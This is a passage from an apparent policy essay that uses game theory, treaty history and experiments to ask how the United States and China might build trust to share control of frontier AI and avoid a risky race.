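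In this model, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds if the two hostile teams know each other's skills. The leader wins but takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a close race becomes very risky. Inspections therefore seem dangerous, because rivals would learn from them how close they are.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. The paper responds to a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the best system is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United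 States and China.

For example, suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 6% if they keep pace with safety research. If they start level with safety research, they are better off going slowly together when the effective risk of disaster is above 4% a year. But each might still be tempted to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of these two patterns, only racing can last when the risk is low and only going slowly can last when it is high. At risks in between, either can last, much as in the assurance game.

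If the firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make one choice and can't react to each other, so they can use what they know only to decide how much risk to take. States could react to what inspectors found, so the newer model is probably a better guide to inspections. But news of a narrow lead could still tempt a government to cut corners.

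In other models, waiting has a benefit. Fudenberg and Koh describe *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, as studying a race over time in which waiting allows further learning. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), longer safety research makes a system safer, though each extra month helps less than the one before. Each competitor has to weigh the added safety against the prize for being first.

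Experiments with simplified races also provide some evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants tended to respond to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of one such race, in which an unsafe move advances a player 1.5 steps and a safe one 1 step. A reckless player there risks only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone, and governments may not behave as volunteers do. Still, the result suggests that the state that is behind may be harder to restrain than the leader.

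### When a state might go first

Waiting makes sense in the payoff example because a state that shares alone gets 0. If that payoff were 1, the threshold would fall from two-thirds to one half. If it were above 2, the state would share whatever the other did, since each state gets only 2 when both hold back.

A government might be willing to slow down first if it feared its own systems more than its rival's. If the most advanced AI is also the most likely to escape control, the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. In the slow pattern that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a leader that gets far enough ahead of safety research stops until either the research or its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing.

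A large lead makes it easier for a state to pause first. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. In the case where the winner takes everything and the outcome depends heavily on who is ahead, their formulas imply that two equal rivals would each join a mutual pause if they thought a catastrophe was at least 1.6 times as bad as winning was good. Each would pause alone only if they thought it was about 9 times as bad. A leader with an 88% chance of winning an even contest would pause alone if it thought a catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad. The follower would still race unless it thought a catastrophe was at least about 3.6 times as bad.

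These results make pausing alone look easier than it probably is, because a "pause" in the formulas means slower, safer development. The 88% leader still has a 62% chance of winning if it pauses while its rival races. A country that actually stopped would lose more of its lead each month. A lead of a year or two, as Trump estimates, might be enough for a six-month delay, but hardly for an indefinite ban.

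Early steps can also require a state to give up so little that it has no need to wait for the others, as with the incident channel. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without asking the Soviet Union to do the same, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. The Soviet Union joined a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States lost little by going first, but its example did not make the Soviet Union follow.

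### Why a leader might refuse anyway

The two states may have different payoffs. Suppose each gets 4 if both share control and 2 if both hold back. Holding back while the other shares gives the follower 3, as in the assurance game, but gives the leader 5. The follower would share if it trusted the leader to share, but the leader would hold back even if it trusted the follower completely. The follower would expect this and hold back too, leaving both with 2. A pledge that bound both states to share would give each of them 4, so even this leader would have a reason to sign. It would still be tempted to break the pledge afterwards, because it would get 5 by holding back while the follower shared.

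A state that is ahead in AI would refuse to sign if it preferred the present competition to sharing control. Suppose it expects to stay ahead, so that neither state sharing control is worth 5 to it rather than 2. Sharing would then leave it worse off even if the pledge were perfectly binding, which was in effect Trump's objection.

The security formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* illustrates the leader's objection. If the leader has a capability of 10, the follower has 6, and the rival's capability is subtracted in full, the leader's security is 4. If they pooled their AI projects and both ended up at 8, the leader's security would fall to 0, even if the follower kept every promise and their combined capability stayed the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises this way of thinking and traces it to an old idea that the strongest side is safest because nobody dares to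 attack it.

The formula leaves out any danger that both countries share. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation. A leader that expected to lose its lead might also decide to share now, because it could get better terms than after its rival caught up. But a follower that expected to catch up would have just as good a reason to delay the deal.

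## Can "I will if you will" pledges break the deadlock?

A government that is afraid to share control alone can pledge to share on the condition that its rival makes the same pledge. Suppose each of the two states in the earlier payoff example can give such a pledge to a trusted third party, which will enforce the pledges only if it receives both. If both states pledge, both share and each gets 4. If only one pledges, both hold back and each gets 2.

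| | The other state pledges | The other state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This state pledges | 4 | 2 |
| This state refuses | 2 | 2 |

The pledge removes the payoff of 0 for sharing alone and the payoff for holding back alone, which was 3 in the assurance game and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. The two games differed only in the payoff for holding back alone, so they are now identical. Let q be the chance that the other state pledges. Pledging is then worth 4q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 2q, and refusing is worth 2. Pledging is therefore better whenever q is above zero, and no worse when q is zero. Without the pledge, a state in the assurance game had to be at least two-thirds sure that the other would share before sharing made sense.

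A pledge that never takes effect might still hurt the government that made it, because opponents at home could attack it for making the offer. If that loss is 0.2, pledging is worthwhile when 2q is at least 0.2, so the government has to see at least a 10% chance that its rival will pledge too, which is still far below two-thirds.

The pledge doesn't help if the leading state prefers the present race. For that state to agree, the other side would have to offer it something more, or it would have to become more afraid of its own AI systems.

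### Who enforces the pledge?

A state that has pledged in the prisoner's dilemma would still rather cheat, because it gets 5 by secretly holding back while the other shares, and only 4 by keeping its promise. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to resume its own AI projects, so that both end up with 2. Cheating then yields 2d + 5(1 − d), or 5 − 3d, on average, so a state gains nothing by cheating if d is at least one third.

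A one-in-three chance of detection is enough in this example only because the prize for cheating is small. If holding back alone were worth 20, perhaps because it led to lasting military dominance, inspectors would need to catch at least eight cheats in nine. In the assurance game, cheating an honest partner brings only 3, so neither state would cheat for gain, though either might cheat out of fear that the other was about to.

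The conditional pledge moves the difficulty from signing to enforcement. A government no longer has to guess whether its rival will go along, but it does have to judge whether it would catch the rival cheating. That seems to be progress, because better inspections can make cheating easier to catch, whereas nobody can inspect another government's intentions.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, prove more general results of this kind. Their players choose rules for responding to what the others do, and cannot change those rules afterwards. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only pair of rules that supports cooperation is for each player to cooperate if and only if the other does. In a stag hunt, the same rule is also safe, since a player who follows it never gets less than they would by playing cautiously.

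Gudmundsson and Hougaard enforce pledges with computer code that nobody can alter. Each player hands over a deposit, and the code calculates what everyone has promised, spends that amount and returns the rest. This suits promises about money, but code cannot open a data centre to foreign inspectors. A state might also willingly lose a billion-dollar deposit in exchange for a decisive lead.

Matching promises also don't guarantee cooperation. If each player promises to do whatever the other does, both keep their promises if they both cooperate, but also if neither does. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of promises by the best outcome consistent with it. Wary governments might not be so optimistic, so somebody has to make sure they end up at the better outcome.

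### Four states with different conditions

The gap matters more when several states each set their own condition. In this invented example, each of four states will join a pool that shares control of AI only if the members, itself included, hold a large enough share of the world's compute.

| State | Share of compute | Joins only if members hold at least |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 85% |
| B | 20% | 80% |
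| C | 10% | 70% |
| D | 10% | 95% |

A treaty normally has a depositary, a government or official who keeps the text and records which states have joined. Suppose the depositary here collects all four states' conditions before any state is bound. It provisionally counts every state as a member, removes any whose condition fails, and repeats the check until every remaining state's condition is met. Because the four states together hold 100%, every condition is met on the first check, and all four join the pool.

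Suppose instead that there is no depositary, and each state decides whether to join by looking at who already has. At the start, no state has joined. If A joined alone, the members would hold 60%, less than the 85% A requires. B alone would hold 20%, and C or D only 10%. So no state joins, although all four would be content in the full pool. "All" and "none" are both stable, and the states stay at "none" because they start there. A common signing moment solves this as the depositary does, because each state can see that the others are joining with it.

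The pool can survive some refusals but not others. If D stays out, A, B and C still hold 90%, which is enough to meet all three states' conditions. If B stays out, the other three hold only 80%, so A and D leave. C is then alone with 10% and leaves as well.

C can also make the pool collapse, even though it has no more compute than D. Without C, the others hold 90%, which is too little for D. When D leaves, A and B hold only 80%, so A leaves, and then B. C has this power because D is so strict. If A accepted 80% instead of 85%, A and B would stay in the pool and C could no longer block the deal, though B still could.

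States have a reason to exaggerate their conditions. State A might privately be content with 80% but announce 95% to put pressure on the rest. If all four announced 95%, any one of them could block the pool by refusing to join, and each could demand concessions for joining.

A participation threshold in a treaty is a simpler version of this procedure, with the same condition for every state. If the threshold were 85%, the treaty would enter into force once A, B and C ratified it. D would then join too, because its membership would bring the total to 100%.

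### How conditional promises do in the laboratory

Economists have studied promises like these mostly as a way to pay for things that benefit everyone. The simplest design is the assurance contract, familiar from crowdfunding websites, in which people pledge money to a project and pay only if the pledges reach a target. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, reviews earlier experiments in which such a target raised more than an ordinary appeal, but warns that the project may lose contributions if the target is too high. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that, if the target is missed, the organiser should pay a bonus to everyone who pledged. In the two-state example, a bonus of 0.5 would make pledging strictly better than refusing, even if the other state was certain to refuse.

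Reischmann tested a design in which people can set different conditions. Groups of five students played 20 rounds, and in each round everyone had 10 points to keep or invest. Each investment gave 6 points to every member of the group, so the investor lost 4 points but the group gained 20. Under the "binary conditional contribution mechanism", a player could say "I will invest if at least k others do", with k from 0 to 4, or refuse to invest. The computer picked the largest group whose conditions all held, much as the depositary does in the four-state example. For example, if three players each required two others, one required four and one refused, the three who required two invested.

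In the last ten rounds, 93% of the players who could make conditional promises invested, compared with 60% of those who could only say yes or no. Reischmann also ran a version in which each player had a 20% chance of getting no benefit from the project, and nobody knew who these players were. The players who did benefit invested 81% of the time with conditional promises and 53% without. The published version, Reischmann and Oechssler's *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (2018), reports the same advantage for conditional promises. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos later extended the design to contributions of any size in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*.

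These results are encouraging, but a computer carried out every promise, and the players had time to learn. In the early rounds, groups with conditional promises did no better than the others. Governments negotiating over AI may get only one or two attempts. When players were unsure who benefited, cooperation also fell sharply near the end, partly because some players tried to free-ride on a group that needed all its members, causing the group to collapse.

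The computer's rule also lets one player benefit from the others' investments without investing. If four players each agree to invest provided three others do, and the fifth refuses, the four invest and earn 24 points each, while the fifth earns 34. The four could punish the fifth by investing only if everyone does, but if the fifth still refused, the four would drop to 10 points each. D is in a similar position to the fifth player in the four-state example. Whether the other states can tolerate such an outsider depends on what it does with its freedom, and a free-rider in AI could be far more dangerous than one in a points game.

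### Matching the lowest pledge, or each other

MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015), in *Price Carbon—I Will If You Will*, propose a stricter rule for climate policy. They imagine ten players with $10 each. Any money the players put in a common pot is doubled and shared equally among all ten, so a player gets back only 20 cents of each dollar they put in. If everyone pledges separately, a selfish player gives nothing. But if a referee makes all ten pay the amount of the lowest pledge, a player who pledges $10 never pays more than the others and finishes with between $10 and $20. All ten therefore pledge $10 and leave with $20.

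The rule works because all ten players want the same thing. One player who preferred an empty pot could pledge nothing and empty it for everybody. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, reports laboratory tests in which groups often came close to the best possible result under a similar rule when everybody had to take part in the negotiation. But nobody can force a state to negotiate over AI, and the paper's overall findings on coalitions were pessimistic.

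States could also promise to match each other's contributions. In a scheme the economist Joel Guttman devised in the 1970s, each party first announces how much it will add to every dollar the others give, then decides on its own basic contribution. Suppose each dollar spent on a shared project returns 60 cents to each of two countries. A country that gives a dollar alone loses 40 cents. If the other has promised to match it dollar for dollar, the project receives $2 and the first country gets back $1.20. Giving is worthwhile at any matching rate above about 67 cents per dollar.

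Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, showed that identical and fully informed parties would reach an efficient result without coercion by offering to match each other's contributions. He later found support for the theory in laboratory experiments (*Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*). *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (2020), a theoretical study of greenhouse gases, found that two countries that differ can also have good reasons to offer to match each other.

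For AI, the United States and China would first have to agree on what counts as a matching contribution. The United States has about seven times as much compute, so if they pooled chips one for one, China would have none left once the United States had given up about a seventh of its stock. If each gave a tenth of its stock, the American contribution would be about seven times as large. Each government could call one of these formulas fair and the other grossly unfair.

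Climate negotiators got stuck on the same kind of question in 1997. According to MacKay and colleagues, the negotiators considered at least ten formulas for sharing out emission cuts, agreed on none, and let each country submit its own number. These ranged from an 8% cut to a 10% increase. MacKay and colleagues compare this to letting drivers choose their own speed limits, which the police could enforce perfectly without slowing anyone down. They propose a single minimum carbon price that every country would have to charge.

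AI has no obvious equivalent of a carbon price. A common cap on the size of training runs would be as simple, but it would stop the leader first. A common duty to admit inspectors to every data centre above a certain size would probably be easier to accept, because both countries' AI projects would lose only their secrecy.

### The Montreal Protocol

Four cases show how conditions of this kind have worked between governments. The most successful is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It would take effect once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. No country consumed as much as a third, so none could block the treaty alone, but it couldn't take effect without most of the big consumers. It entered into force on schedule in January 1989, when its members accounted for about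 82% of consumption. Every country has since joined.

The threshold was only part of the reason. The treaty also banned members from importing the chemicals from non-members, and later from exporting to them, which made staying out expensive. In the two-state table, this is like cutting the payoff for refusing from 2 to 1. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so.

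The big consumers also had much less to fear than they would with AI. Substitutes for the chemicals were being developed, and the US government expected the health benefits to far exceed the costs. A country that cut its use early didn't risk attack by those that hadn't. Montreal is good evidence that a threshold can get willing states to act together, but not that it can persuade a state to give up a strategic lead.

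### How Russia gained a veto over Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for industrial countries. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft write in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* that the negotiators began with the sensible idea that each country should have to contribute only if all followed the same rule. Only a participation threshold survived in the final text. For the treaty to take effect, at least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

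The United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions and Russia for 17.4%. If every other industrial country joined, the treaty could still take effect if one of them stayed out, but not if both did. In 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew American support. The remaining countries accounted for 63.9%, or only 46.5% without Russia, so Russia now had a veto that the drafters had never explicitly given it.

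Russia won concessions by holding out on ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. In 2001 the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed on terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the treaty took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after the Kyoto conference.

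The concessions made to bring the Kyoto Protocol into force gained very little. Russia's target was to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed. Developing countries, including China, had no limits, which was one reason the United States refused to ratify. In July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries. When the first round of targets ended in 2012, Canada had already withdrawn, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take new ones. The threshold for entry into force determined when the commitments took effect, but it couldn't ensure that they required large cuts or that countries would keep making them.

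The same accident could happen with a compute threshold. In the four-state example, A's refusal to lower its condition gives C a veto, and C might not discover this until D's position becomes public. Drafters can check for such cases in advance by working out which states each likely refusal would make essential.

### Forty-four keys to the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much more demanding threshold. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, which the negotiators chose because they took part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The list was meant to ensure that no country with nuclear potential could keep testing while the others were bound, but it also allowed any of the 44 to block the treaty by not ratifying it.

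In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the treaty (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. According to the Associated Press at the end of August, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have neither signed nor ratified; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

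Requiring every state on a long list to ratify is risky even when most of them are willing. If each of 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying, and their decisions were independent, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 10%. The decisions are in fact linked, which can make matters worse. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, noted around 2010 that some of the states yet to ratify had tied their decision to that of the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. The center also says that Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification. The condition was intended to reassure states that the others would join, but it has given several of them a reason to wait.

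The treaty has still been of some use. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for it to take effect, told the UN that there had been more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, AP reports. His organisation has also built a worldwide system to detect tests. The treaty doesn't fully explain this restraint, since the major nuclear powers had mostly stopped testing by the time it opened for signature. The restraint also may not last, because both the United States and Russia threatened late in 2025 to resume testing. A treaty on AI could likewise encourage good behaviour before it entered into force, but its rules would not yet be binding.

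### The European Union's 30% offer

In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. It offered to go to 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The offer was unilateral, so the EU itself would judge whether the others had done enough.

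Other governments did not take up the EU's conditional offer. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, governments made only voluntary national pledges, and the EU kept its formal target at 20%. According to MacKay and colleagues, China pledged no more than it had already expected to do, and India pledged even less.

The offer was probably too small to change anyone's plans. The extra ten percentage points amounted to roughly 1% of the world's annual emissions, so other governments would have had to make expensive changes at home for a benefit they would barely notice. They also couldn't tell exactly what would count as acceptance, because the offer relied on the words "comparable" and "adequately". The unconditional 20% might have inspired others to follow, but *Why Paris Did Not Solve the Climate Dilemma*, by Cooper and colleagues, finds that leading by example usually has only a small effect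 in experiments, particularly when the players differ from each other.

A same-day exchange of data-centre inspectors between the United States and China would avoid both problems, because each side would gain something valuable and would know what it had to do to accept. A vaguer offer to "accept reasonable limits if others behave responsibly" would resemble the European offer.

### Which states should be able to block a treaty?

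If a treaty can't take effect until every important state ratifies it, each of them can veto it, as the test-ban treaty shows. France's parliament ended the plan for a European army this way in 1954, since all six signatories had to ratify it. But if a treaty can take effect without the important states, it may bind only countries that pose little danger to each other and leave them exposed to the states that didn't join.

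The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed the second course, requiring 50 ratifications from any countries. It took effect in January 2021, less than four years after it opened for signature. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons has joined. *The status of the TPNW*, published by the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor in 2026, counts 33 of Asia's 45 states as members, signatories or other supporters. Their support may strengthen the moral case against the weapons, but it doesn't protect them from a nuclear attack by a state outside the treaty.

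The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, contained a compromise. It was to take effect only after every eligible state had joined, but any state could waive this condition for itself. Most did, and the treaty was operating among them by 1969, while Argentina and Brazil were not fully bound until 1994. All 33 countries of the region are now members. Like the depositary's procedure in the four-state example, the waiver let willing states go ahead without those that refused. They could take that risk because neither Argentina nor Brazil had a nuclear weapon or was about to attack them.

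A treaty that limits frontier AI could hardly work without the United States and China. Their compute and military power give them vetoes that no choice of threshold can remove, but drafters can avoid giving vetoes to other states. A treaty could name those two countries and require a share of the remaining compute without specifying whose, so that no third state could copy Russia's tactics. Drafters would also have to consider states that own little compute but could help others cheat. A threshold based on compute alone would miss Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them.

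Penalties for countries that stayed out were important to the Montreal Protocol's success, but they would work unevenly here. The United States and its allies could deny advanced chips to most countries that refused to join. They already deny the best chips to China, so that threat would add little pressure there, and no country could make a similar threat against the United States. China's best leverage is probably its dominance in rare earth metals, which chipmakers and many other industries need. But threatening to restrict them could also start a trade war, as it nearly did in 2025.

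## Does handing over control in steps reduce the risk?

A state that hands over control all at once can lose a great deal if its rival cheats. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling suggested dividing a large promise into many small ones. In his example, two people are each willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second has a reason to keep the money, and because both can foresee this, they may never agree. If they instead pay in a hundred instalments of $10,000, each can test the other's good faith, and a person who stops as soon as the other misses a payment never loses more than $10,000.

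### Ten small steps

The same idea works in the assurance game, where a state gets 4 if both share control of AI, 3 if it alone holds back, 2 if both hold back and 0 if it alone shares. Suppose the two states divide the transfer into ten equal steps, each worth a tenth of those payoffs. If p is the chance that the other state shares, then sharing at any one step pays if

0.4p ≥ 0.3p + 0.2(1 − p),

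which gives p ≥ 2/3, exactly as before. Taken by itself, each small step requires as much confidence in the rival as one big step would. But a government that misjudges its rival has much less to lose. A state that shares everything while its rival holds back ends up 2 worse off than if neither had shared. If this happens at the first of ten steps, the state loses only 0.2 and can stop there.

A first step is also worth more than its own payoff, because it keeps the later steps available. Suppose the rival is either sincere, and will share for as long as the other state does, or will never share at all. A state that tries the first step gets 4 in total if its rival is sincere. If not, it gets 1.8, because it loses one step and then stops. A state that never shares gets 2.1 from a sincere rival, which gives up after the first step, and 2 from an insincere one. If s is the chance that the rival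 is sincere, trying the first step pays when

4s + 1.8(1 − s) ≥ 2.1s + 2(1 − s),

or s ≥ 2/21, which is just under 10%. So a government that is far too doubtful to hand over everything at once may still have a good reason to try one step. Schelling made the same point in words: dividing the promise takes most of the risk out of the first contribution, because both sides can see how much the later ones are worth.

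Each time a rival honors a step, a government should also become more confident that it will honor the next. Suppose the government starts out 50% sure that its rival is sincere, and thinks a sincere rival would honor every small step and an insincere one would honor any given small step half the time. Its confidence that the rival is sincere rises to 67% after one honored step, 80% after two and 89% after three. But if an insincere rival would honor every small step while waiting for a valuable one to cheat on, honored small steps should not change the government's confidence.

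Control of AI won't divide into ten equal parts. A state gives up far more when it closes its own laboratories in favour of a joint one than when it starts reporting training runs. Small steps also give states chances to cheat a little at a time. Schelling noticed that someone facing a single, drastic punishment can advance bit by bit without ever doing anything bad enough to provoke it. A state that hid 1% of its chips at each step might get away with it if the only penalty were cancelling the whole treaty. The threat of a smaller penalty for a smaller breach would be more credible.

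### When cheating pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, where holding back alone is worth 5, steps can still help if there is no known last step. Suppose every step has the same payoffs and a state stops sharing for good once its rival cheats. A cheat then gains 1 now (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 at every later step (2 instead of 4). Let δ, the Greek letter delta, stand for how much a state values the next step compared with the present one. Sharing pays if

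4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. Each state has to value the next step at least a third as much as the present one. The condition is the same if all the payoffs are a tenth as large.

A government that places a high value on future benefits can still fall below the one-third threshold, because δ includes the chance that the next step will matter at all. Suppose the next step is a year away and a government values next year's benefits at 80% of this year's. If it also thinks there is only a 40% chance that the bargain will still matter by then, δ is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, and the government cheats. A bigger payoff from holding back alone raises the threshold. If that payoff were 20, δ would have to be at least 8/9.

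A fixed timetable can undo the benefit of moving in steps. If both states know that step ten is the last, neither risks losing later cooperation by cheating then. Each therefore expects the other to cheat at step ten whatever happens at step nine, so neither has a reason to cooperate at step nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. In practice, people rarely follow this reasoning all the way back. In Reischmann's experiments on conditional promises, for example, cooperation fell sharply only near the end. The problem also doesn't arise in the assurance game, because a state that trusts its partner does better by sharing even at the last step.

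Drafters could reduce the danger by giving members a lasting benefit that the others can withdraw, such as time on a shared data centre. Small steps also help because they reduce the gain from cheating. If a state would gain 1 by cheating an honest partner in a single transfer, it would gain only 0.1 by cheating at one of ten equal steps. Damage to its reputation worth slightly more than 0.1 would then deter it even at the last step, while a single transfer would require damage worth more than 1.

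### A step that reassures

Instalments usually need a prior agreement, but in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to start alone, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a friendly act in advance, carries it out on the promised date and invites the other side to do something similar. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger. If it takes advantage, the government pushes back just enough to restore its position, then tries again. The Belfer Center explains that each step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country's security.

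For example, the United States could announce that Chinese inspectors may visit one large American data centre on 1 March, admit them that day and invite China to open one of its own by June. If China declined, the United States would have revealed the contents of only one building. The Senate would not need to approve a treaty first.

Osgood wanted the early steps to be safe, but a step that gives up nothing is also easy for a hostile state to take. In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance, a useful step gives up enough that an untrustworthy state would not take it, but not so much that it would ruin a trustworthy one. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) finds that such steps can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

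*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a model in which two states interact twice, and neither knows whether the other is "benign" or "hostile". A benign state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, as in the assurance game. A hostile state prefers to exploit a cooperative partner, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The stakes of the first round can be smaller or larger than those of the second. If they are too small, a hostile state will cooperate in the first round so that it can gain more by exploiting the other in the second. If they are too large, even a benign state will find it too risky to cooperate. In between, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so each state can tell which kind the other is.

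With the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use, if there is a one-in-three chance that the other state is benign, the first round reveals whether it is as long as the first-round stakes are between two-thirds and twice the second-round stakes. If the chance is one in ten, the first-round stakes must be between a fifth and a quarter of the second-round stakes. Greater mistrust calls for a smaller first step, but in Kydd's model some size always works.

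Starting small therefore has a drawback. The first of ten equal steps is worth only a ninth of the other nine together, so many hostile states would honor it to reach the later steps. The incident channel between the United States and China has the same drawback. A large prize makes the problem worse because a hostile state will give up more to look trustworthy. With the payoffs from the earlier two-state examples, including 5 for a successful cheat, no first step would separate benign states from hostile ones if the chance that the rival was benign were below about 29%. Kydd's optimism would be even harder to justify if cheating could win a state a decisive lead in AI.

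A friendly step may also weaken a government's bargaining position. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) distinguishes states trying to show that their goals are compatible from states using coercion to get a better deal. The United States and China are doing both, holding AI safety talks during a dispute over chips, and either may fear that a concession will make it look desperate. Schelling thought a record of small, successful bargains could help, because a government with good reason to expect a response doesn't look overeager when it makes an offer.

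### Starting small in the laboratory

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested gradual steps on 256 people in Beijing, most of them students, who played in groups of four. In each period, everyone had 20 points and chose whether to put a fixed stake into a common pool. If all four did so, each got back twice the stake. If anyone refused, those who had put in their stakes lost them.

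The three main sets of 18 groups faced different stakes for the first six periods and the same high stake for the next six. The high stake was 14 points in most sessions.

| Stakes in the first six periods | Groups in which all four contributed in the last period |
|---|---|
| High from the start | 3 of 18 (16.7%) |
| 2 points throughout, then a sudden jump | 6 of 18 (33.3%) |
| Rising by 2 points a period, from 2 to 12 | 11 of 18 (61.1%) |

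When the stakes jumped suddenly, the share of people contributing fell by only about 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups fell by about 40 points, because one refusal was enough to make a group fail. After a failed period, fewer than 20% of groups succeeded in the next one. A staged AI treaty might have similar trouble if some members were likely to miss its first step.

The players then joined new groups. At first, 86% of those who had experienced gradual steps contributed, compared with 74% of the others, but the difference soon disappeared. This is a small reason to doubt that deals on farm trade would build trust for a deal on AI, though the same two governments would be involved in both, whereas the players had new partners.

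Nobody in this experiment could profit from the others' contributions without also contributing, so the players only had to solve an assurance problem. The evidence for starting small is weaker in a prisoner's dilemma. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) in which people played a prisoner's dilemma twice. The players did best when the stakes were smaller in the first game, but cooperation was still low in the second.

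Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory more directly. They had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play his two-round game for small sums of money. Each player knew whether their own payoffs were benign or hostile, but knew only the odds for their partner's. As Kydd's theory implies, pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. Higher first-round stakes also made cooperation better evidence of good intentions. Benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, but nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much.

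Even so, the players cooperated much less than the theory implies. Only 54% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round when a partner had a two-in-three chance of being benign and the first-round stakes were at their most helpful level. When that chance was one in three, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even with moderate stakes. Many players were too pessimistic. In one version of the game, a benign player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating in the first round and $0.65 by holding back, yet some held back. Diplomats may judge such odds better than students do, but they also have far more to lose.

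GRIT did fairly well in early experiments. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against one of four programmed opponents. The GRIT opponent declared its general intention, announced each move and sometimes retaliated if the other side took advantage, while another opponent made deceptive announcements. Lindskold also reviewed the wider evidence that year and found that it broadly supported Osgood's ideas, particularly the value of announcing a friendly act and then carrying it out. But the opponents in these tests followed a script, whereas a real government could abandon GRIT after one embarrassment.

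### What happened in 1963 and 1991

President Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center. In a speech on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and Moscow stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Within a week the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would stop making strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline on 20 June, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. In October Kennedy approved sales of wheat to the Soviet Union.

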